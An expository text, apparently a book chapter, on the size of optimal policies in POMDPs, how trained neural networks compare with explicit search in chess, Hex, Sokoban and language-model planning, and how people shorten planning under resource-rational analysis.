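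The example also has an almost optimal policy that fits on one line: always answer "unsatisfiable." With 10 variables, the formula has 8,000 random clauses, and a given assignment satisfies each one with probability 7/8. The formula is so unlikely to be satisfiable that this policy loses less than 10⁻⁴⁶⁰ in expected reward. Liberatore's theorem concerns exact optimality, and a large optimal policy may be no better in practice than a trivial one.

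A designer with limited storage could look for the best policy that fits, but even comparing candidates exactly is hard in a compact MDP. Liberatore shows that deciding whether a given policy's expected reward exceeds a given number is as hard as deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. If each step sets one variable at random and the final reward is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the fraction of satisfying assignments. Simulating the policy many times gives a good estimate of that fraction but may not show whether it is at least one half.

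### Near-optimal policies

An estimate from simulation is enough for near-optimal policies, and Golowich and colleagues use one to extend the 1987 theorem to them. They start from the stronger reduction by Lusena and colleagues, which turns any problem in PSPACE into POMDPs with a wide gap, where the best value is either at least some number v or below v − 3ε for a margin of ε.

Suppose every POMDP had a short description of a policy within ε of the best. Someone who wanted to show that the optimal value is at least v could supply that description. A checker would simulate the policy many times and accept if its average total reward was at least v − 2ε. If the optimal value is at least v, the supplied policy is worth at least v − ε, so the checker usually accepts. If the optimal value is less than v − 3ε, every policy is worth less than v − 3ε, so the checker usually rejects, whatever description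 it receives.

If total reward lies between 0 and 10 and ε is 0.5, 220 simulated runs give the correct answer with probability at least 2/3. The wide gap lets the checker use a random sample instead of every sequence of coin flips, which the earlier proof had to cover because a false formula might fail on only one of them.

Golowich and colleagues also allow much longer descriptions, up to 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ symbols for any fixed c. With c = 2 and logarithms to base 2, a POMDP of size 1,024 could have a description of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, about 10³⁰, which is far too long to store. They prove that, for any fixed margin ε and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, even descriptions up to this limit are not always enough unless the exponential hierarchy collapses to its second level.

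The exponential hierarchy has the same alternating form as the polynomial one, but the strings may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. Theorists also consider its collapse unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. If P equaled NP, the exponential hierarchy would collapse, so a proof that it does not collapse would also prove P ≠ NP.

### How informative observations shorten the policy

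In an observable POMDP, where every observation carries some information about the state, a near-optimal policy needs only a short window of recent history. Golowich and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed degree of observability, there is always a near-optimal policy with a description of quasipolynomial size. This description can still be too long for any computer to store, but the general impossibility result does not apply.

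The saving does not depend on there being few beliefs. In one of their examples, an agent starts in one of m places but does not know which. Each action names two places, i and j, and moves the agent to j if it is at i. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. A sensor shows the agent's place half the time and is blank the other half. If m is 100 and the sensor stays blank, the agent can reach about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ beliefs by choosing different actions.

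Nearly all of them are irrelevant to expected reward. A single reading reveals the agent's location, and the agent can then track its own moves exactly. The chance of 50 blanks in a row is about one in 10¹⁵, so a window of 50 steps almost always contains a reading, and the agent can forget everything before that window. A policy that acts badly when the window contains no reading loses very little expected reward.

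### Growing families and single tasks

The theorems concern families of POMDPs whose sizes grow without limit, and rule out a polynomial bound on policy size that holds for every member. Any one POMDP with a finite horizon has an optimal policy of some definite size, but the theorems do not give that size, and their proofs do not identify a particular POMDP whose policy is too large.

A function that eventually exceeds every polynomial can also grow slowly at realistic sizes. For example, n to the power log log n, with logarithms to base 2, is only about 9 billion at n = 1,000, and an ordinary disk can hold that many symbols. The theorems are compatible with optimal policies whose size grows this slowly or exponentially.

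They are also worst-case results, and the problems people want to solve may have much shorter optimal policies. In the long-run tiger problem, for example, the optimal policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the other door. Fortnow and Gasarch (2025), in *AI and Intro Theory*, describe a similar experience with NP-complete problems, and treat a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than to give up.

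A neural network counts as a description in the theorem's sense, because computing its output takes time roughly proportional to its number of weights. If the assumption about PSPACE holds, then for any polynomial limit on the number of weights, some POMDPs have no optimal policy that a network within that limit can represent, however the network is trained. This result doesn't show that a particular network fails at a particular task, which would require analyzing that task or testing that network. Even when a small optimal network exists, training may not find it.

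If an agent combines a stored policy with computation at decision time, the theorem applies only when the computation for each decision takes polynomial time. An agent that can spend exponential time on a decision needs to store only the model, and can run the recursive algorithm from the PSPACE proof whenever it has to act.

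## Trained neural policies compared with explicit search

A trained neural network is an amortized policy, meaning that most of its computation happens during training. The training algorithm processes millions or billions of example situations and adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to good choices or correct values. To choose an action, the agent only runs the current situation through the network, which takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations.

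Some decisions are much harder than others. In chess, recapturing a piece may need no look-ahead, while the benefit of a sacrifice may appear only ten moves later. A search program can spend longer on the sacrifice, but a plain network uses the same amount of computation for both positions. The theoretical limit on stored policies gives no figures for any particular game, so researchers have measured how much worse networks play without search.

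Most of their experiments use games in which the players see the whole board, but which have far too many positions for backward induction.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict how a chess engine would score each move. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the engine, Stockfish 16, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted score.

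The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 91% of the points on average.

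Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included two engines, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without their usual search. Both engines have a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
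| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | One move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

With 400 simulations, Leela is 440 Elo points stronger than its value network alone, which gives it an expected score of about 93% against that network. The transformer was about 400 points weaker than the engine that had scored its training data, but it took an average of 57 milliseconds per move, compared with the engine's 1,525.

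Chess masters who studied the transformer's games traced most of its losses against programs to one tactical blunder per game. Even a low blunder rate matters in a long game, because a player who blunders on 1% of moves will blunder at least once in about a third of 40-move games.

Two other failures came from the network's input and training data. Its input was only the current board, so it could not detect that a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. In POMDP terms, it acted on its latest observation while part of the state lay in the history. The training data also scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten, so the network could keep switching between winning plans and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were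 clearly winning, so the program still used some search.

The neural policy also played worse in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, the rating of a smaller version with 9 million parameters fell from 2054 to 1539.

### Exchanging training for search

If training and search can both improve play, a designer has to decide how to divide computation between them. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computation spent on one can replace computation spent on the other in Hex, a two-player game about connecting opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then had saved versions of them play roughly 700 million games against each other.

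On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training allowed search to be cut by a factor of about 15 without weakening play. This trade-off continues until the search covers only a single position. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

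Whether to train longer or search more therefore depends on how many decisions the agent will make. Suppose training a network takes as much compute as searching on a million moves. Training it ten times as long takes additional compute equal to searching on nine million moves, and cuts the search compute for each later move by 14/15. The extra training saves compute overall after about 9.6 million moves.

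Difficulty still grew with board size, whether the computation went to training or to search. The training computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that trend continued, a 13 × 13 board would need about 2,400 times as much training computation as a 9 × 9 board.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that runs once per decision may still look ahead, because its later layers can build on what its earlier layers computed. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network with the external search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

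The researchers first changed a detail of each position, such as the placement of one piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced one square's activations with those from the changed position. If the network's probability for the correct move fell, the original activations had carried information needed to choose that move.

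The square where the player's *next* move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of first move. Replacing that square's activations in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The same replacement on the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role would reduce it only to 37%.

Another intervention deleted one of about 1.5 million numbers that control how information flows between squares. This number controls the flow from the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting it was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

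Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the player's second move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The probe shows only that the activations contain this information, but the interventions show that the network uses it to choose its first move.

These experiments followed a single line of play in puzzles selected for difficulty, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives or looks ahead in ordinary positions. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and some evidence that the network considers several lines. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position.

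The network may find the right move internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded a move from each layer of the same network and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

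To test whether a learned preference for safety was responsible for the lost solutions, the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Apparently, a preference for safety that helps in most games had been outweighing the network's correct calculations.

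### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that the game is PSPACE-complete. Researchers have studied in detail one type of network that learns Sokoban from rewards, without a model of the game or a search program. It has three layers and runs them three times before every move.

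Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the activations at each square whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's intended route. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the map became a better predictor of what it later did.

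The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. With edits to the third layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the first set and 80.6% of the second by the long route. With random edits of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. The map is therefore part of what determines the agent's moves.

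These were simple, specially built levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead on harder, standard levels. Their edits redirected a box about half the time, and 82.5% of the time when they could choose any new direction that did not obviously trap it.

The network also learned to use extra moves to gain computation, since its budget per move was fixed. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about three quarters of the early ones disappeared when the researchers let it compute for six steps before its first move. The added computation also raised its success rate by 4.7%.

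Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to several complete plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. They also adapted the network, which had been trained on 10 × 10 levels, to larger boards and tested it on long but simple zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor level up to 15 × 15 but none that were 16 × 16 or larger, no matter how long it computed.

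A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explained the algorithm. Certain groups of activations each store planned pushes in one direction. The network's weights extend these planned paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and erase the last few steps of a path that hits an obstacle. Clearing the memory of the 59 groups that store paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the 37 other groups. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 lengthened the plans and let the network solve a 40 × 40 level.

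So a trained policy can contain a planning procedure as well as stored answers. But the procedure searches only a limited number of steps ahead, and its results compete with learned habits.

### Search guided by a network

AlphaZero combines a network with explicit search. For each position the search reaches, the network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to every move. The search resembles POMCP's, but its bonus for rarely tried moves depends on the network's probabilities. In a simplified form, it picks the move a with the highest value of

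Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of a so far, P(a) is the probability from the network, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried a, N is the total number of simulations at this position, and c is a constant. The engine plays the most visited move. Training then adjusts the network to predict those visit counts and the final result of the game. Each round of training therefore stores some of the last round's search in the weights, and the next search starts from a better network.

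The network's probabilities save a great deal of work when they are accurate, but if they are too low for a good move, the search takes much longer to find it. Suppose c is 2, results range from −1 to 1, and the favorite's estimated value is 1 higher than an untried move's. If we ignore the favorite's bonus, which shrinks as it is visited more, the search first tries the other move after about 100 simulations if P = 0.05 and after about 10,000 if P = 0.005.

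Sandmann and colleagues observed this drawback in puzzles that Leela's policy network had solved internally but then got wrong. With enough simulations, the full engine found the solutions, but it needed fewer when it took its probabilities from the network's second-to-last layer. A very short search would often have been enough, because in 97% of these puzzles the network's estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

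### Language models that reason before answering

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word). A reasoning model generates a long working text before it answers, and this text can be longer for harder problems. Its computation per decision can therefore vary, even though it has no separate search program.

For several years, language models failed even at simple planning tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows how quickly this changed. The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition and used a program to check every plan. The language models had no tools, while the conventional planners, which search explicitly, had 30 minutes and one processor core per task. In a second version of the tasks, they replaced all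 meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

| Planner or model | Tasks solved | With names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Longer problems remain harder, though the two available benchmarks can be compared only roughly. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks on average across four task sets in PlanBench, an older test whose block-stacking tasks involve at most five blocks and 16 steps. The smaller GPT-5-mini solved 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, which include up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

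A plan's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for moving passengers by elevator. In block stacking, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, which makes the plan long but requires little foresight. In Sokoban, where a wrong push may be irreversible, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

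The models needed clusters of graphics processors, while the conventional planners typically needed seconds on one core. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, and still solved fewer tasks. The benchmark counted any valid plan as a success. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues report that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage there. Scores on this benchmark therefore provide little evidence about exact maximization.

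More reasoning text does not necessarily mean deeper planning. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they turned 9,696 reasoning texts into trees of the moves each model had considered. Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more when the researchers raised only its reasoning effort.

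The gain came from considering more first moves. Once the researchers controlled for that, looking further ahead did not predict winning. They then compared two formulas for predicting a model's choice from its tree. One passed values back from the deepest positions, as backward induction does, and the other scored only the positions right after each first move. The second formula predicted better for every model analyzed. When only one formula was right, it was the second in 1,236 cases and the first in 512. Cutting paragraphs out of the reasoning also showed that the choice depended mainly on the shallow parts.

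On average, the models' written reasoning extended 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, compared with 4 to 6 for people. The human figure was estimated from the moves people played, while the models' figure came from what they wrote. A model may also plan without writing anything down. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents where a line of text should end before writing the words that lead there. Chen and colleagues had to exclude models, including GPT-5, whose makers release only summaries of their reasoning, so their result may not hold for the strongest systems.

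### Errors that remain after more search

More search corrects a mistake if the search can reach positions where the mistake's consequences show up. This is true of tactical blunders in chess, so 400 simulations raise Leela's puzzle score from 88.6% for the policy network alone to 99.6%. Search also corrects the network's tendency to undervalue sacrifices, but this takes more computation.

Search does not supply information missing from its input or correct a wrong objective. A chess program given only the current board could search indefinitely without determining which positions had already occurred twice. If every forced win counts as 100%, a deeper search that finds ten such wins still has no basis for choosing the fastest.

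When information is hidden, the search method itself can introduce an error. Programs for card games often deal the unseen cards at random, find the best play for that deal as if all the cards were visible, and average over many deals. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem may either take a sure reward of 5 or commit to opening one of the two doors without listening. In every sampled arrangement, the best play is to open the prize door, for a reward of 10. The average is therefore also 10, so the program rejects the sure reward, although opening a door blindly is worth −45. The method assumes that the agent can act differently in situations it cannot tell apart, an error that game researchers call strategy fusion.

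In Gin Rummy, *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) found that search over random deals won at most about 26% of games against a strong rule-based opponent, fewer than trained networks that did no search. The same search won 85% when it could see the hidden cards, so a lack of computation was not its main problem. In Hearts, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding this kind of search to rule-based strategies did not improve results overall across five runs, and attributed losses in three of them to strategy fusion at deep search settings.

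POMCP avoids the error because simulations with the same history share averages, whatever hidden state they started from. In the example with the sure reward, its estimate for opening a door would settle near −45.

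## How people shorten their planning and whether the shortcuts are optimal

People plan routes, meals and chess moves with far less computation than a search program uses, so they must leave most possible futures unexamined. Psychologists study which ones by giving volunteers planning problems small enough to model exactly and comparing models of their choices. Some of the shortcuts they have found come close to the best use of limited effort, but others lose people money.

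### Stopping at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move among six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed sum. Once they had learned the layout, the volunteers started each round in a random box and tried to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves, which meant choosing among up to 256 sequences.

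Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the volunteer's group, and a reward of 140 pence could follow. In the group with losses of 140 pence, there was always a sequence that avoided the large loss and was as good as any that included it. In the other two groups, avoiding the loss could mean missing the best sequence.

A model that looked to the end of every sequence predicted 77% of the volunteers' choices. The best model predicted 91%. It assumes that a person who is imagining a sequence may stop after any move and count everything beyond it as zero. The value the person assigns to a move is then

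r + (1 − γ) · (value of the best continuation),

where r is the move's own gain or loss and γ is the probability of stopping there. The model has one γ for large losses and another for all other moves. The first was higher in 40 of the 46 volunteers. Suppose a loss of 70 leads to a gain of 140. Together the two moves earn 70 pence, but to someone who stops after large losses with probability 0.6, they look like a loss of 14.

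Huys and colleagues call this pruning. They found no difference in how strongly the three groups pruned, although pruning didn't reduce earnings in one group and reduced them a lot in the others. A general dislike of losses doesn't explain the pruning. The volunteers weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but adding pruning still improved the model after the researchers allowed for that.

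The volunteers also relied on what they had learned about particular boxes. Moving from box 6 to box 1 cost 20 pence but led toward a large reward, and they made this move 90% of the time when they had enough moves left to collect it. On the last move of a round, they could not reach the reward, and the other button paid 20 pence. They still chose box 1 about 40% of the time, using a stored value instead of a one-step calculation.

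### Leaving details off the map

A planner can also save effort by simplifying the problem before searching it. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people do this well. Volunteers moved a dot through mazes on an 11 × 11 grid, each with seven obstacles that might or might not matter for the route.

In the model, a person keeps a set c of obstacles in mind, ignores the rest, and finds the best plan π(c) for the simplified maze. The value of keeping that set is

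U(π(c)) − |c|,

where U(π(c)) is what the plan achieves in the real maze and |c| is the number of obstacles kept. Each step through the maze also costs 1. Keeping an obstacle in mind is therefore worthwhile if it saves more than one step. If ignoring a wall would lead to three extra steps, remembering it has a net value of 2, while remembering a wall that affects no sensible route has a net value of −1.

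In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings tended to be high for the obstacles the model kept and low for those it dropped. A later experiment used obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best route. Afterward, participants picked which of two locations had contained an obstacle, and the model also predicted their accuracy and confidence.

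People might remember an obstacle only because they had looked at it or passed it. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed the same displays to people who had no route to plan and had others follow a marked trail through the mazes. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups. They also tested ten other predictors, including two search algorithms and several measures of distance. In all nine sets of measurements, removing the model from the combined analysis caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

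This is good evidence that people plan with simplified maps and that the simplifications are sensible. It is weaker evidence that they are optimal, because that conclusion assumes each obstacle kept in the map counts against it as much as one extra step. Memory is also an indirect measure of what people were thinking about, although people who had to uncover obstacles with a mouse while planning showed a similar pattern.

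*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same trade-off to driving. A driver who thinks only about the car ahead while overtaking has a simpler problem than one who also considers the other lane, but the plan may end in a crash.

People can also shorten their planning by setting subgoals. With two options at every step, a ten-step plan has 1,024 possible sequences, but a subgoal at the halfway point splits it into two five-step plans with 32 each. The planner will miss the best route if that route does not pass through the subgoal. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) models people as weighing the planning saved against the quality of the route, and its model predicted which subgoals people chose in a large experiment.

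### Choosing which steps to inspect

Mental search is normally invisible, but a computer task can reveal it by requiring a click for each future step a person wants to consider. In one such task, 95 volunteers guided a cartoon spider through a web in three moves. The web hid sixteen rewards, each worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Each click revealed one reward and triggered a three-second wait. Before moving, volunteers could click as often as they liked, but they had to work outward from the spider's position.

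The researchers used backward induction to compute the best clicking strategy for a given cost per click. The volunteers averaged 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They usually continued along whichever route looked best so far. This method, called best-first search, is close to optimal in this task. The optimal strategy was the best model of 45 volunteers' clicks, some version of best-first search was the best model for 41, and the other nine fit neither.

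A second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large rewards and losses could appear. When they could appear only on the first step of each path, it was better to check all the first steps before looking further along any of the paths. When they could appear only on the last step, it was better to follow one path to its end before starting another. People adapted to both arrangements, and in the second they clicked past small losses to find out what was at the end.

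In a third experiment, people could click in any order and often started from the end if the largest rewards were there. But when rewards were equally variable everywhere, they mostly planned forward, with 92% of their clicks following a step they had already revealed, compared with 76% for the optimal strategy. This habit barely reduced their performance, because strictly forward planning was nearly as good as the optimal strategy.

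These volunteers look much more flexible than those who stopped at large losses in the box task. One likely reason is that the web displayed everything a person had already found, while volunteers in the box task had to remember the layout and keep a running total in their heads. The web task also gave volunteers frequent practice in learning where large rewards tended to be. Its results show that people can allocate inspections well, though they may be worse at allocating unaided thought.

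### How far ahead people look

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a harder problem, the four-in-a-row game that Chen and colleagues later gave to language models. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. In their model, a player scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and extends the most promising line of play. The player also drops low-scoring branches and sometimes overlooks a feature.

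When fitted separately to each of 40 volunteers, the model predicted 41% of their moves in games not used for the fitting, far better than guessing among the empty squares. The squares its search visited also resembled those that players looked at in an eye-tracking experiment.

Thirty people practiced over five sessions and gained an average of 90 Elo points, which means they would be expected to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The researchers attributed 36 of these Elo points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players did not get better at judging which features mattered, but 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, who had started with poorer judgment, did. The mobile users also planned more deeply with practice.

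When another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated planning depth rose with the time limit but their playing strength did not. According to the model, they overlooked more features when they had the most time, which canceled the benefit of looking further ahead.

The estimated depth of four to six moves is uncertain. The model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. Later moves in a line are also less certain than the first few. The finding that depth increases with practice is more reliable, since it held across different versions of the model.

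Newer studies suggest that people adjust how much they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), volunteers collected gems in problems whose minimum required planning depth ranged from one to eight. At each required depth, their initial plans best matched those of a simulated planner with exactly that depth. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) found that players think longer in positions where extra computation is more valuable, and that this pattern is clearer in stronger players.

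People who are new to a game search much less than practiced players. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (July 2026) compares two models of how people judge unfamiliar games. One searches about five moves deep, a setting taken from van Opheusden and colleagues' practiced players. The other, which the researchers favor, searches less deeply and uses simpler evaluations. Planning depth therefore varies with the game and with how well the person knows it.

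### Resource-rational analysis

Whether a shortcut is optimal depends on what thinking costs. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, compare ways of making a decision rather than the decisions alone. A method is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited computation, with the cost of thinking counted against the quality of the decision. Among the methods h that a particular brain can carry out, it is the one with the highest value of

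E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h].

The first term is the expected utility of what the person does or believes after using the method. The second is the value of what the person could otherwise have done with the time and mental resources the method uses.

For example, suppose a person in the web task has found a route worth 5 points and could inspect one other, which is worth −10, −5, 5 or 10, each with probability 1/4. Only a 10 would improve on the first route, by 5 points, so inspecting has an expected benefit of 5/4 = 1.25 points. If the effort and the wait together are equivalent to losing 2 points, inspecting lowers the expected net result by 0.75. The person should then take the first route, despite a one-in-four chance that the other is better. If the effort and the wait were equivalent to losing only 1 point, inspecting would raise the expected net result by 0.25.

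The same reasoning can justify taking the first option that is good enough, a rule that Herbert Simon called satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths describe someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If the second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, they may take it without looking at the other five. For some problems where gathering information takes time or other resources, such a rule is the best available method.

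To turn the formula into a testable model, Lieder and Griffiths propose five steps. In the web task, they look like this:

1. Define the problem and its ideal solution: find the three moves with the highest total reward.
2. Specify which mental operations are available and what they cost: a person can reveal one reward at a time, at a fixed cost, or stop.
3. Find the method that makes the best trade-off between reward and cost.
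4. Compare the clicks it predicts with the clicks people make.
5. Revise the assumptions where the predictions fail, then repeat the process or stop.

The fifth step is useful but risky. People planned in forward order without needing to, so the researchers added a preference for forward search to their models, which improved the predictions. But researchers who can add a new preference after every failure can make almost any behavior look optimal. Testing the revised model on a new task guards against this. When 93 people planned road trips by looking up hotel prices in any order they chose, the optimal model with the added preference again predicted their behavior best.

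The pruning in the box task is harder to explain as optimal. A fixed rule of not planning past large losses might be worthwhile in everyday life if bad outcomes usually lead to more bad outcomes, but Huys and colleagues did not measure whether they do. Without such evidence, showing that pruning saves effort does not show that it saves enough to justify the lost income.

People also deviate in the opposite direction. Lieder and Griffiths cite work on simple perceptual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, in which people collect more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach as a method for building models rather than a new standard for judging human reasoning.

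### The problem of choosing what to think about

The main objection to this approach is that finding the best way to think may be harder than solving the original problem. Inspections are themselves a sequence of decisions, and the value of the first inspection depends on what the person will do next.

Suppose one route is worth 12 points for certain. Another passes two hidden stops, each worth 10 or −10 with equal probability, and inspecting a stop deducts 1 point. The best strategy is to inspect one stop, then inspect the other only if the first is worth 10. With probability 1/4 both stops are worth 10, and the second route beats the first by 8 points. The expected benefit is therefore 8/4 = 2 points and the expected deduction is 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. A person who considers only the next inspection would miss this gain, because even if that stop is worth 10, the second route has an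 expected value of only 10 and they would still take the first.

As with the first listen in the tiger problem, a person who judged each inspection separately would miss the gain, but working out the full strategy takes effort. If that effort lowers the person's total by more than half a point, taking the sure route immediately would have been better. Deciding whether to make the effort also takes effort, so the same question arises again, with no obvious end.

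Deciding what to inspect can also be an enormous problem even when the original is tiny. Once all the rewards in the spider's web are visible, finding the best route only requires comparing eight sums, but the problem of which rewards to reveal has more than four billion possible states. Similarly, Ho and colleagues' model finds the best simplified maze by planning with all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, including the full set. With 30 obstacles, there would be about a billion subsets. An agent that simplified its problems this way would do much more work than one that planned with every obstacle from the start.

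Choosing the best method for a single problem is at least as hard as solving the problem. Suppose the available methods include, for every action, the rule "take this action without thinking", which requires no computation. No method can beat the rule that names the best action, so finding the best method also means finding the best action. The formula can describe an easier task only if one method has to serve many different problems.

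### Why approximation is not a general cure

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that approximating an intractable calculation can be intractable too. The common reply that people only approximate the ideal calculation therefore doesn't show that a brain could do it. Because a brain has limited resources, a theory that credits it with a calculation should show that the calculation is feasible in a realistic time.

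Their example comes from inference rather than planning. A person observes some evidence and looks for the most probable explanation, which is an assignment of true or false to each of a set of hypotheses. Finding it is NP-hard. So is finding an assignment whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can do any of these for all inputs.

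Researchers who simulate approximate inference often find their programs fast and accurate. Kwisthout and colleagues consider this consistent with the intractability results, because the programs succeed on a limited range of inputs, which the theory should identify. For example, the most probable explanation is easy to find if the network of dependencies has bounded treewidth, which roughly means that it is close to a tree. In a chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, where each depends only on the one before, a method like backward induction needs about 400 multiplications instead of a search through roughly 10³⁰ assignments.

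The same argument applies to planning. Finding even a loosely approximate solution is PSPACE-hard in general, but near-optimal planning is much faster in theory when observations are informative. In both cases, most of the speedup comes from restricting the inputs.

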